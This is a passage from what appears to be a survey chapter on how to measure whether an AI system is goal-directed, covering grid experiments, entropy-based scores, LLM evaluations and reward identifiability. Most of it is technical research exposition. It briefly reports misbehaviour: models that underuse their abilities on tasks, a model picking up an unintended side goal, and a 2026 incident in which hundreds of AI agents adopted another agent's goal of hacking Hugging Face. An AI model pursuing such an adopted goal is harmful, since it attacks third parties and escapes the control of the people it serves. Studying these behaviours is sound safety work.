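Varied situations favour the agent description. Suppose the ten steps fall into two contexts, five in each, and the system always moves one way in the first and another way in the second. Each context contributes a factor of $3!\,5!/8!=1/56$, so the path's probability under the device description falls to $1/3136$. Its probability under the agent description stays at $1/44$, because the same goal explains both halves of the path, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to about 0.99. This is a small example of Bennett's point about food-seeking.

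### Results on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a simulator where a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons. For each mixture, they report the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gives to the triangle's path. A lower value means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to a factor of ten in probability.

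| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The first two results are as hoped. The odds are about 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device and over 900 to one that the triangle going straight to the balloon is an agent.

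In the detour, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away. Every actual move on the grid takes it one step closer to the balloon or one step further away, so if it never bumped into a wall, it made 51 moves towards the balloon and 15 away from it. The hypothesis that it wants the blue balloon therefore correctly predicts more than three moves in four, on a route that is hard to reproduce with reflexes. Orseau and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the inefficient route.

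For the random moves, blind guessing, with a probability of 1/4 for each action, would score $100\ln4\approx138.6$, which is better than either mixture. The method still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because it only compares the two descriptions with each other and doesn't test whether either is better than guessing. For the circling triangle, the four balloon goals also scored slightly worse than guessing, which would score 34.7 over 25 steps.

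The wall-following result needs more care. Orseau and colleagues admit that people may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and reply that the behaviour seems to lose its agency once someone describes it as a simple reaction to a wall ahead. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it. Avoiding walls was not among the goals, so the score of 45.6 shows only that the triangle wasn't trying to reach a balloon. (The paper also gives a figure of 17.2 for the negative log-probability of an agent here, when the two scores imply about 25.5. The device wins easily with either figure.)

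With only four goals, the experiment also avoids the difficulty McGregor and colleagues raised, that every deterministic policy is the best one for some combination of goal and environment. None of the four balloons represents the goal "do exactly what this triangle does". But the experimenters excluded such goals themselves, rather than relying on the method to do so.

The experimenters also chose the triangle's actions themselves. They had no trained policy whose goal was in doubt, and the examples are clear cases of the behaviour they were meant to illustrate. The results show that the calculation gives sensible answers in such cases, but nobody compared those answers with human judgement, which Orseau and colleagues say would be informative. They describe the probability as subjective, because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025)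 similarly argue, from the theory of reinforcement learning, that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference.

### Systems that change their goal

So far each agent has had one goal for the whole path. People often change goals partway, as Orseau and colleagues note, citing work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum on how observers infer intentions. In another of the paths Orseau and colleagues test, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this path well. The device mixture scores 64.5 and the agent mixture 92.1, so the triangle is classified as a device.

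To deal with this, Orseau and colleagues borrow a technique from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two ways of combining predictive models. The first, a weighted average of the models, predicts almost as well as the best *single* model, which doesn't help if different models are good at different times. The second averages over *sequences* of models, so that one model can take over from another. There are far too many sequences to add up one by one (four goals over 50 steps give $4^{50}$ sequences), but a simple recursion gives the same total while keeping only one weight for each model.

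In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, the system may drop its current goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The observer updates the weight of each goal as follows:

$$w_{t+1}(R)=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_t(R)\,P(a_t\mid h_t,R)}{\sum_{R'}w_t(R')\,P(a_t\mid h_t,R')}+\frac{1}{t+1}\,w_1(R).$$

The fraction in the middle is the ordinary Bayesian update. The last term moves each goal's weight slightly back towards its starting value. Without it, a goal that predicted the first twenty moves badly would have almost no weight left when the system turned towards it.

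The chance of switching falls over time, so a system that never switches incurs a very small penalty. The probability of keeping the same goal through $t$ steps is at least $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac1{t+1}$, so the penalty is at most $\ln(t+1)$. Each change of goal adds about $\ln(t+1)+\ln4$, which is 4.8 at step 30.

With switching allowed, the agent's score on the path falls from 92.1 to 30.3, a drop far larger than the penalty for one switch. The probability that the triangle is an agent is now close to 1. The weights also show how the observer's opinion changes along the path. From about the third step to the nineteenth, the triangle seems to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one, but the weights don't yet single out which. After it turns back, its new target remains uncertain until it has passed the entrance to the middle corridor, when the green balloon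 becomes clearly the most probable.

Without a penalty for switching goals, an observer could describe much aimless wandering as a series of brief pursuits, and so classify systems as agents too easily. Orseau and colleagues therefore say that a system can switch goals and still count as an agent if the switches are rare.

The answer in this example also depends strongly on the class of agents. With the same path and the same devices, letting the agent change its goal shifts the odds from about a trillion to one in favour of a device to hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent. The comparison is not quite even, though, because Orseau and colleagues did not let the devices switch rules halfway.

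The switching technique did not work well with the exact average over error rates, so Orseau and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 instead. They warn that this approximation may become less accurate after a few hundred steps, though their paths are usually shorter than that. On the other paths, allowing switches made little difference.

### Larger policies

The observer has to solve a planning problem for each goal before calculating any probabilities. That is easy for four balloons on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues say that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, and that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

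Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to get round the calculation by sampling. They note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. In place of the agent mixture, they draw a reward function at random and compute an optimal policy for it. In place of the device mixture, they pick an action at random for each state. They then measure how goal-directed a policy $\pi$ is by the ratio

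$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random actions})}.$$

With equal prior weights, this ratio is the odds of agent against device. Here the observer starts from the whole policy instead of a single path. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10}$ possible policies, a little over a million. A policy that is optimal for one random reward in a thousand would therefore have a ratio of about 1,000.

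Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by generating many policies of both kinds and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of having come from a reward function, their estimate is $G=p/(1-p)$.

The first test of this method used 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Policies that came from reward functions did this less often and tended to visit states with more ways out. But the method depended on the structure of the environment. When the outcomes of actions were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 sampled reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, and none appeared more than about three times. In such an environment, being optimal for some reward hardly distinguishes a policy from a random one.

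Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on policies for Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They changed 70 to 80 actions in policies that had learned the task, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings should have dropped, but they stayed roughly the same. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped the actions around in a way that left a stationary taxi stationary. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to how often a policy keeps the taxi in place, and they describe their Taxi results as inconclusive.

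## Measuring how well an objective predicts a policy

Blind guessing predicted the randomly moving triangle better than either the agent mixture or the device mixture did, but the method still had to favour one of the mixtures. An alternative is to measure how much better an objective predicts the policy's actions than blind guessing does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score needs no prior over objectives and no list of devices.

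### The most random policy at each level of success

Orseau and colleagues used a behaviour model that treats all mistakes alike. MacDermott and colleagues instead use the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most random distribution that fits what they know, because any other choice adds an assumption. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when every action is equally likely. In this case, they know the policy's average utility.

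For a utility function $U$ and an observed policy $\pi$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List every level of expected utility that some policy could attain.
2. For each level $u$, find the most random policy that attains it, $\pi_{U,u}$.
3. Among these, find the one that best predicts $\pi$, meaning that it gives the highest average log-probability to the actions $\pi$ takes.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform guess would give to the same actions.

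As a formula, with $|A_t|$ for the number of actions available at step $t$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{u}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_{U,u}(a_t\mid h_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right].$$

The list in step 1 runs from the worst possible performance to the best, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. When there is only one decision to make, the most random policies all have the same form:

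$$\pi_\beta(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid a,h]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid a',h]}}.$$

The rationality parameter is $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy chooses the best action more often. When $\beta$ is positive, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is not true of a fixed error rate.

### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

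The paper's main example is a mouse at the centre of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it.

Under the model, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. This equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta}=4$, so the best-fitting rationality parameter is $\beta=\ln2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then

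$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50.$$

A uniform guess gets $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the score is 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Each move by the mouse adds 0.19 nats on average. Over twenty separate trials that comes to about 3.9 nats, or odds of roughly 47 to one.

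### Seeking and avoiding get the same score

The list of attainable utilities also includes levels below what random behaviour would achieve. The most random policies at those levels have a negative $\beta$, so they favour the worse action. The same calculation for other mice gives a symmetrical table:

| Probability of moving to the cheese | Best-fitting $\beta$ | Score for "it wants the cheese" |
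|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | $\infty$ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | $\ln 2$ | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | $-\ln 2$ | 0.19 |
| 0.0 | $-\infty$ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the top score for wanting it. An observer can therefore infer from the score alone that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse is trying to reach it. Orseau and colleagues had a similar problem when they averaged over all error rates.

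MacDermott and colleagues point this out. They think it fits the intuition that the score measures how unlikely it is that the policy's performance is an accident, since a policy that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. They also suggest correcting for it by making the score negative whenever the policy gets less utility than a random one. If the aim is to find out *which* goal a policy has, it may be simpler to rule out negative values of $\beta$. The fleeing mouse then scores 0 for wanting the cheese and 0.69 for wanting to avoid it.

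### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score.

The first is that rescaling the utility function from $U$ to $aU+b$, for any nonzero $a$, doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ changes to compensate. (A negative $a$ reverses the goal, which is the sign problem again.) A common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which puts the utility function straight into the formula for $\pi_\beta$ with $\beta$ fixed at 1, lacks this property. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability is then $-0.13$ with $U$ and $-0.018$ with $2U$, although the two describe the same preferences. For the mouse that goes there 80 per cent of the time, doubling the utility instead lowers the figure from $-0.53$ to $-0.82$, which is worse than guessing.

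The score lies between 0 and $\sum_t\ln|A_t|$. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one, or the only worst one, scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, reaching 13.9 nats for ten decisions with four actions each, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Finally, the score is 0 for any utility the system cannot affect. All policies then attain the same utility, so the most random of them is the uniform policy, which predicts behaviour no better than random guessing.

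Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this last property with two cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. They accept that the theorem may cover the missing cheese but think the result for the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model. The formula seems to handle both cases. Every policy gets the same utility, so the score is 0, which means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. This question is harder because the score can't distinguish these goals if they predict the same moves.

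### When the objective is unknown

An observer often suspects something about a system's goals but has no precise objective to test. For example, MacDermott and colleagues consider a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The class can be all the functions of a chosen set of "target variables". If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to consider. Utility is higher with the cheese in the first, higher without it in the second, and the same either way in the third. The first two always get the same score.

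The choice of targets matters because enlarging the class can raise the score but never lower it. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since the class then contains the reward for doing exactly what the policy does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. They suggest leaving actions out of the targets, as an alternative to a simplicity prior. But leaving out the variable the system actually optimises for makes the score misleadingly low.

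They also prove that if a system can influence some distant outcome $T$ only through nearer events $S$, it scores at least as high for $S$ as for $T$. The proof gives each nearer event a utility equal to the average utility of the distant outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility for $S$ as for $T$, so any prediction based on the distant goal can also be made from the nearer one. An agent with plans for next week must therefore seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow. This means we can detect goals without looking far ahead, but we can't tell from a high score for $S$ whether the system pursues $S$ for its own sake.

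### The calculation for longer tasks

Most tasks involve a series of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues provide an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The observer works backwards from the last step, calculating a "soft" value for each action:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[U_t+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',a')}\right].$$

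This is ordinary planning with a softened maximum, and it allows for mistakes the system may also make later. The most random policy at each level of utility chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)}$.

To find the best $\beta$, the observer starts with a guess and calculates how much utility the model policy would get with that value. If the observed policy gets more, the observer raises $\beta$, and if it gets less, the observer lowers it. The score has only one peak as $\beta$ varies. When the objective is unknown, the observer represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts its weights along with $\beta$. That search can get stuck at a lower peak, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. The observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough.

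A consequence of these equations limits what the score can detect. In the sum of the log-probabilities along a path, the terms for the intermediate steps cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\big[\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[U]-F(\beta)\big]+\sum_t\ln|A_t|,$$

where $F(\beta)$ is the expected value of $\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q_1(s,a)}$ at the start and doesn't depend on the observed policy. Two policies that earn the same utility on average therefore get the same score for that utility, however differently they behave. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, just like a mouse moving at random, so it scores 0 for wanting the cheese even though anyone could predict its every move.

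### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind also pushes it up one square. The reward is $+10$ on the goal square, $-10$ on a cliff square and $-1$ anywhere else.

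One experiment used policies that move at random a proportion $\epsilon$ of the time and otherwise choose the best action. The score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 at $\epsilon=0.1$ to 0.20 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and nearly 0 at $\epsilon=0.7$. With an unknown utility function over states, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. So as a policy becomes more random, it stops looking directed towards any goal.

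The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | Score for the environment's reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall in the middle column by arguing that more policies do well when a task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy was trying to succeed. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation. In the first row, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the other score, because the environment's reward is a function of the state. It is lower, probably because the search missed the best function.

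Comparing the two experiments also shows that the score depends heavily on the behaviour model. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but a policy with only 10 per cent random moves scored 2.4. The cliff is probably the reason for the drop. A random move is as likely to land the agent on the cliff as to send it on a harmless detour, while the maximum entropy model assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Only a low $\beta$ can fit a policy that makes so many of them.

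In the last row of the table, the policy is optimal for a reward that covers four squares, but it always heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts its behaviour much better, so by the predictive definition, that is the policy's goal. This goal differs from the objective the experimenters optimised the policy for, even though nothing went wrong in the optimisation.

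The score also may not carry over to new situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

### Looking for goals in a network's activations

Besides their ratio of reward-based to random policies, Xu and Rivera test a second ratio, which compares policies trained on sparse rewards (close to zero in nearly every state) with policies trained on ordinary random rewards. They use sparseness as a stand-in for simplicity. Their classifiers couldn't tell the two kinds of policy apart in the small environments with ten states. They could in Taxi, but another test adds to the doubts about the classifiers there. Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the normal task and replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi still, and the classifiers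 for the original ratio rated the altered policies as *more* goal-directed.

Xu and Rivera then studied the internals of a language model, for which they could not sample optimal policies. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on a set of mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and the other from a single token chosen at random. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier placed those trained on one token at the sparse end of its scale, those trained on ten in the middle, and those trained on all tokens at the other end.

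The classifier evidently detects something that carries over between datasets, but it's hard to see why that should be goal-directedness. The error on a randomly chosen token is, on average, the same as the error on the whole text, so both versions had the same objective, and one had a noisier training signal. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary and say that a ground truth to check them against is hard to find.

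Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a search can succeed. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. However, their experiment used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations, which may be easier to interpret. The experiment also supports using behavioural methods, since running the networks on a few examples from each task would probably have told them apart.

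### Tests on language models

MacDermott and colleagues' score mixes up two things that people usually keep separate. Since it depends only on the utility a policy gets, a system that tries hard but lacks the skill gets the same low score as one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raise this objection against several earlier measures, including the one that Everitt himself had helped to develop. They propose measuring how far a system uses the capabilities it has:

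$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_\pi]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb E[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the system's actual result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the system could achieve by fully using its abilities. In an invented example, a model has to build a tall tower. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, so its score is $1.5/2=0.75$. A system that does worse than random gets a negative score, so the score now distinguishes seeking an objective from avoiding it.

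To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 per cent. They first asked the model just to estimate a block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as well in the full task.

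They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did worse than its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

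This method assumes that the observer already knows the goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt, and they note that training may have given it other goals, such as keeping its answers short. A low score could mean that the model is pursuing one of those instead. Goals can also come from other AI agents. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which one agent supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and hundreds of others adopted it.

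In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of a second objective in a much simpler setting. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, but only two thirds were in mazes. The researchers then added a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. With the key present, about 97 per cent of moves were optimal, and three quarters of the others were towards the key. "Reach the goal" therefore predicts nearly everything the model does on these grids, and adding "collect keys" would predict many of the exceptions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

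Arghal and colleagues also examined whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid. The CoinRun agent raises the same problem, because it may have the coin as its goal but misrepresent where the coin is. They trained a probe, a small network that reads information from another network's activations, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on a grid with few walls. Overall, 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one, so the real grid still predicted the moves slightly better. In preliminary tests, altering the activations changed the model's moves only when every layer was altered at once, so the researchers could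 not establish that the model uses the map recovered by the probe to choose its moves.

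## Why many objectives fit the same behaviour, and how a simplicity prior chooses

When two objectives predict a policy's behaviour equally well, the observer's prior determines which one counts as the policy's goal. Whether more evidence would help distinguish them depends on why their predictions match.

### Rewards that never differ and rewards that haven't differed yet

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first, which they call *representational* unidentifiability, occurs when different rewards favour the same behaviour in every possible environment. Suppose an agent's rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but the optimal behaviour stays the same. They compare this to counting in dollars or cents. They also include the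 constant reward in this category because it makes any behaviour optimal, though the behaviour models described earlier do penalise it.

Other rewards predict the same behaviour only in the situations the observer has seen. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also like another square, $y$, and pass through it whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. An experimenter can tell which by moving the walls. If the agent settles at $y$ when $y$ is four steps away and $x$ is eleven, then with a discount factor of, say, 0.8, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^{7}\approx0.21$ times as much to it as $x$.

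In CoinRun, the objectives "get the coin" and "reach the end" are experimentally ambiguous on the training levels, and moving the coin distinguishes them.

A less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add a payment to every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

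The extra rewards, once discounted, cancel along the path, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. If $\Phi$ is higher near the coin, $R'$ rewards the agent for approaching the coin, but the best policies don't change. So "make progress towards the coin" and "get the coin" can describe the same goal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity is harmless if every reward compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended application. By that standard, representational ambiguity is harmless for the predictive definition, which can treat rewards that differ only in this way as the same goal. Experimental ambiguity is harmless only if the observer never needs to predict behaviour in new situations.

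### What more varied environments can settle

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter makes the agent choose between pairs of states and runs a knockout tournament to find the best and worst ones.
2. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

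The experimenter can test all the remaining states at once, and each round halves the uncertainty. Ten rounds determine every state's reward to within about a thousandth of the difference between the worst and best rewards. The scale and zero point remain arbitrary because no experiment can determine them.

Real experimenters have less control over the environment. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. Even the best estimate from a single maze had, on average, an error of more than 5 in at least one square.

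In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of the reward function a single policy leaves undetermined. They assume that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, that leaves 100 of the 400 numbers undetermined.

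Cao and colleagues show that the undetermined numbers correspond to the values of the states, where a state's value is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. A move may be attractive because it gives reward immediately or because it leads to a state with high value, and we can't tell which from one policy. A second agent with the same reward but a different discount rate weighs future reward differently, so comparing the two can separate these explanations. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents are enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if their discount rates or environments differ in the right way.

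In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this requirement into a condition that researchers can check. They stack the transition probabilities of the two environments, adjusted for discounting, into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$.

They also prove that observing any number of agents doesn't identify the reward if the environments all include something that changes by itself and that the agents cannot influence, such as the weather. An agent's reward might include a bonus for sunny days, but the bonus would never affect its behaviour. An experimenter who could give the agent control over the weather would soon discover the bonus. So whether an ambiguity is representational or experimental depends on which environments the observer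 counts as possible.

These theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, apart from the deliberate randomness that Cao and Rolland allow. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that learns about the new environment and plans again, but much less so for a network whose training stopped before the environment changed. An observer who assumes optimality rules out the possibility that the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the coin and that it misjudged where the coin was.

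### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what happens if the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is. They are interested in inferring the preferences of people, who make systematic mistakes, but their formal results apply to any deterministic policy.

A pair $(p,R)$ describes an agent, where $R is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is a behaviour model that gives one action in each situation rather than probabilities over actions. A pair is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

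Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and what the policy $\pi$ would do in every situation. Even so, *every* reward function $R$ is compatible with the policy, because there is a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Observing the policy in more varied environments can't rule any out, because the observer already knows what the policy would do in them. McGregor and colleagues found that any deterministic policy is optimal for some goal in some environment, but Armstrong and Mindermann also let the planner vary, which makes every goal compatible with the policy.

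The natural response is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then describe three degenerate pairs:

- The planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner is greedy, taking whichever action pays most immediately, and the reward is $R_\pi$, which pays 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
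- The planner takes whichever action pays *least*, and the reward is $-R_\pi$.

None of these tells the observer anything about what the agent wants, but they are all very simple relative to the policy. To see why, start with any compatible pair $(p,R)$. Running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the pair's. A few extra instructions then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. With $\ell$ for description length, as before, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the extra instructions,

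$$\ell(\text{degenerate pair})\le\ell(\pi)+c_2\le\ell(p,R)+c_1+c_2.$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always within a small constant of the minimum.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If $-p$ is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then acts as $p$ would, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$, and the description is hardly any longer. The reversed pair would describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to stay away from the end of the level but always doing the opposite of what would help.

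Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people, the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. To describe someone's preferences sensibly, we have to specify which of their actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that is not in the policy. They present this part of the argument as mostly qualitative.

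The conjecture seems less plausible for a simple game-playing network. Even if the sensible pair of planner and goal is the shortest, it may be only slightly shorter than the alternatives. In an invented example, a competent planner takes 1,000 bits to write down and the goal "reach the end" takes 50. The network does exactly what this planner would do for this goal.

| Planner | Reward | Planner bits | Reward bits | Total |
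|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competent | Reach the end | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Opposite of competent | Avoid the end | 1,005 | 55 | 1,060 |
| Always returns this policy | Zero everywhere | 1,070 | 5 | 1,075 |
| Greedy | Do exactly this | 20 | 1,070 | 1,090 |

A prior that halves an objective's probability with every extra bit still makes "reach the end" about a thousand times as probable as "avoid the end". But this advantage comes from the ten extra bits it takes to reverse two signs. In a different programming language, that difference could be larger, smaller or negative.

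### Fixing the behaviour model in advance

The argument that ruled out "do exactly what this network does" as a goal relied on the length of that objective and assumed the same behaviour model for every objective. If the observer decides in advance that the planner is competent, only the reward bits in the table count. "Reach the end" then takes 50 bits and "do exactly this" takes 1,070, so the gap grows from 40 bits to 1,020. "Avoid the end" is ruled out because a competent planner with that goal would behave differently. Ruling out the degenerate objectives convincingly therefore requires both a simplicity prior and a fixed behaviour model.

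This is the best available defence of the predictive definition, which already includes a behaviour model. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the observer needs some such assumption. They call it *normative* because it concerns what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, and the observer cannot learn it from the agent's actions. They suggest that people can agree about each other's preferences because they share such assumptions.

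The drawback of fixing the model is that it may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models assume some form of noisy optimality, while human behaviour departs from this in systematic ways. For example, most models discount the future at a constant rate, but people put extra weight on the near future. They think no one will realistically ever have a model free of such errors. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

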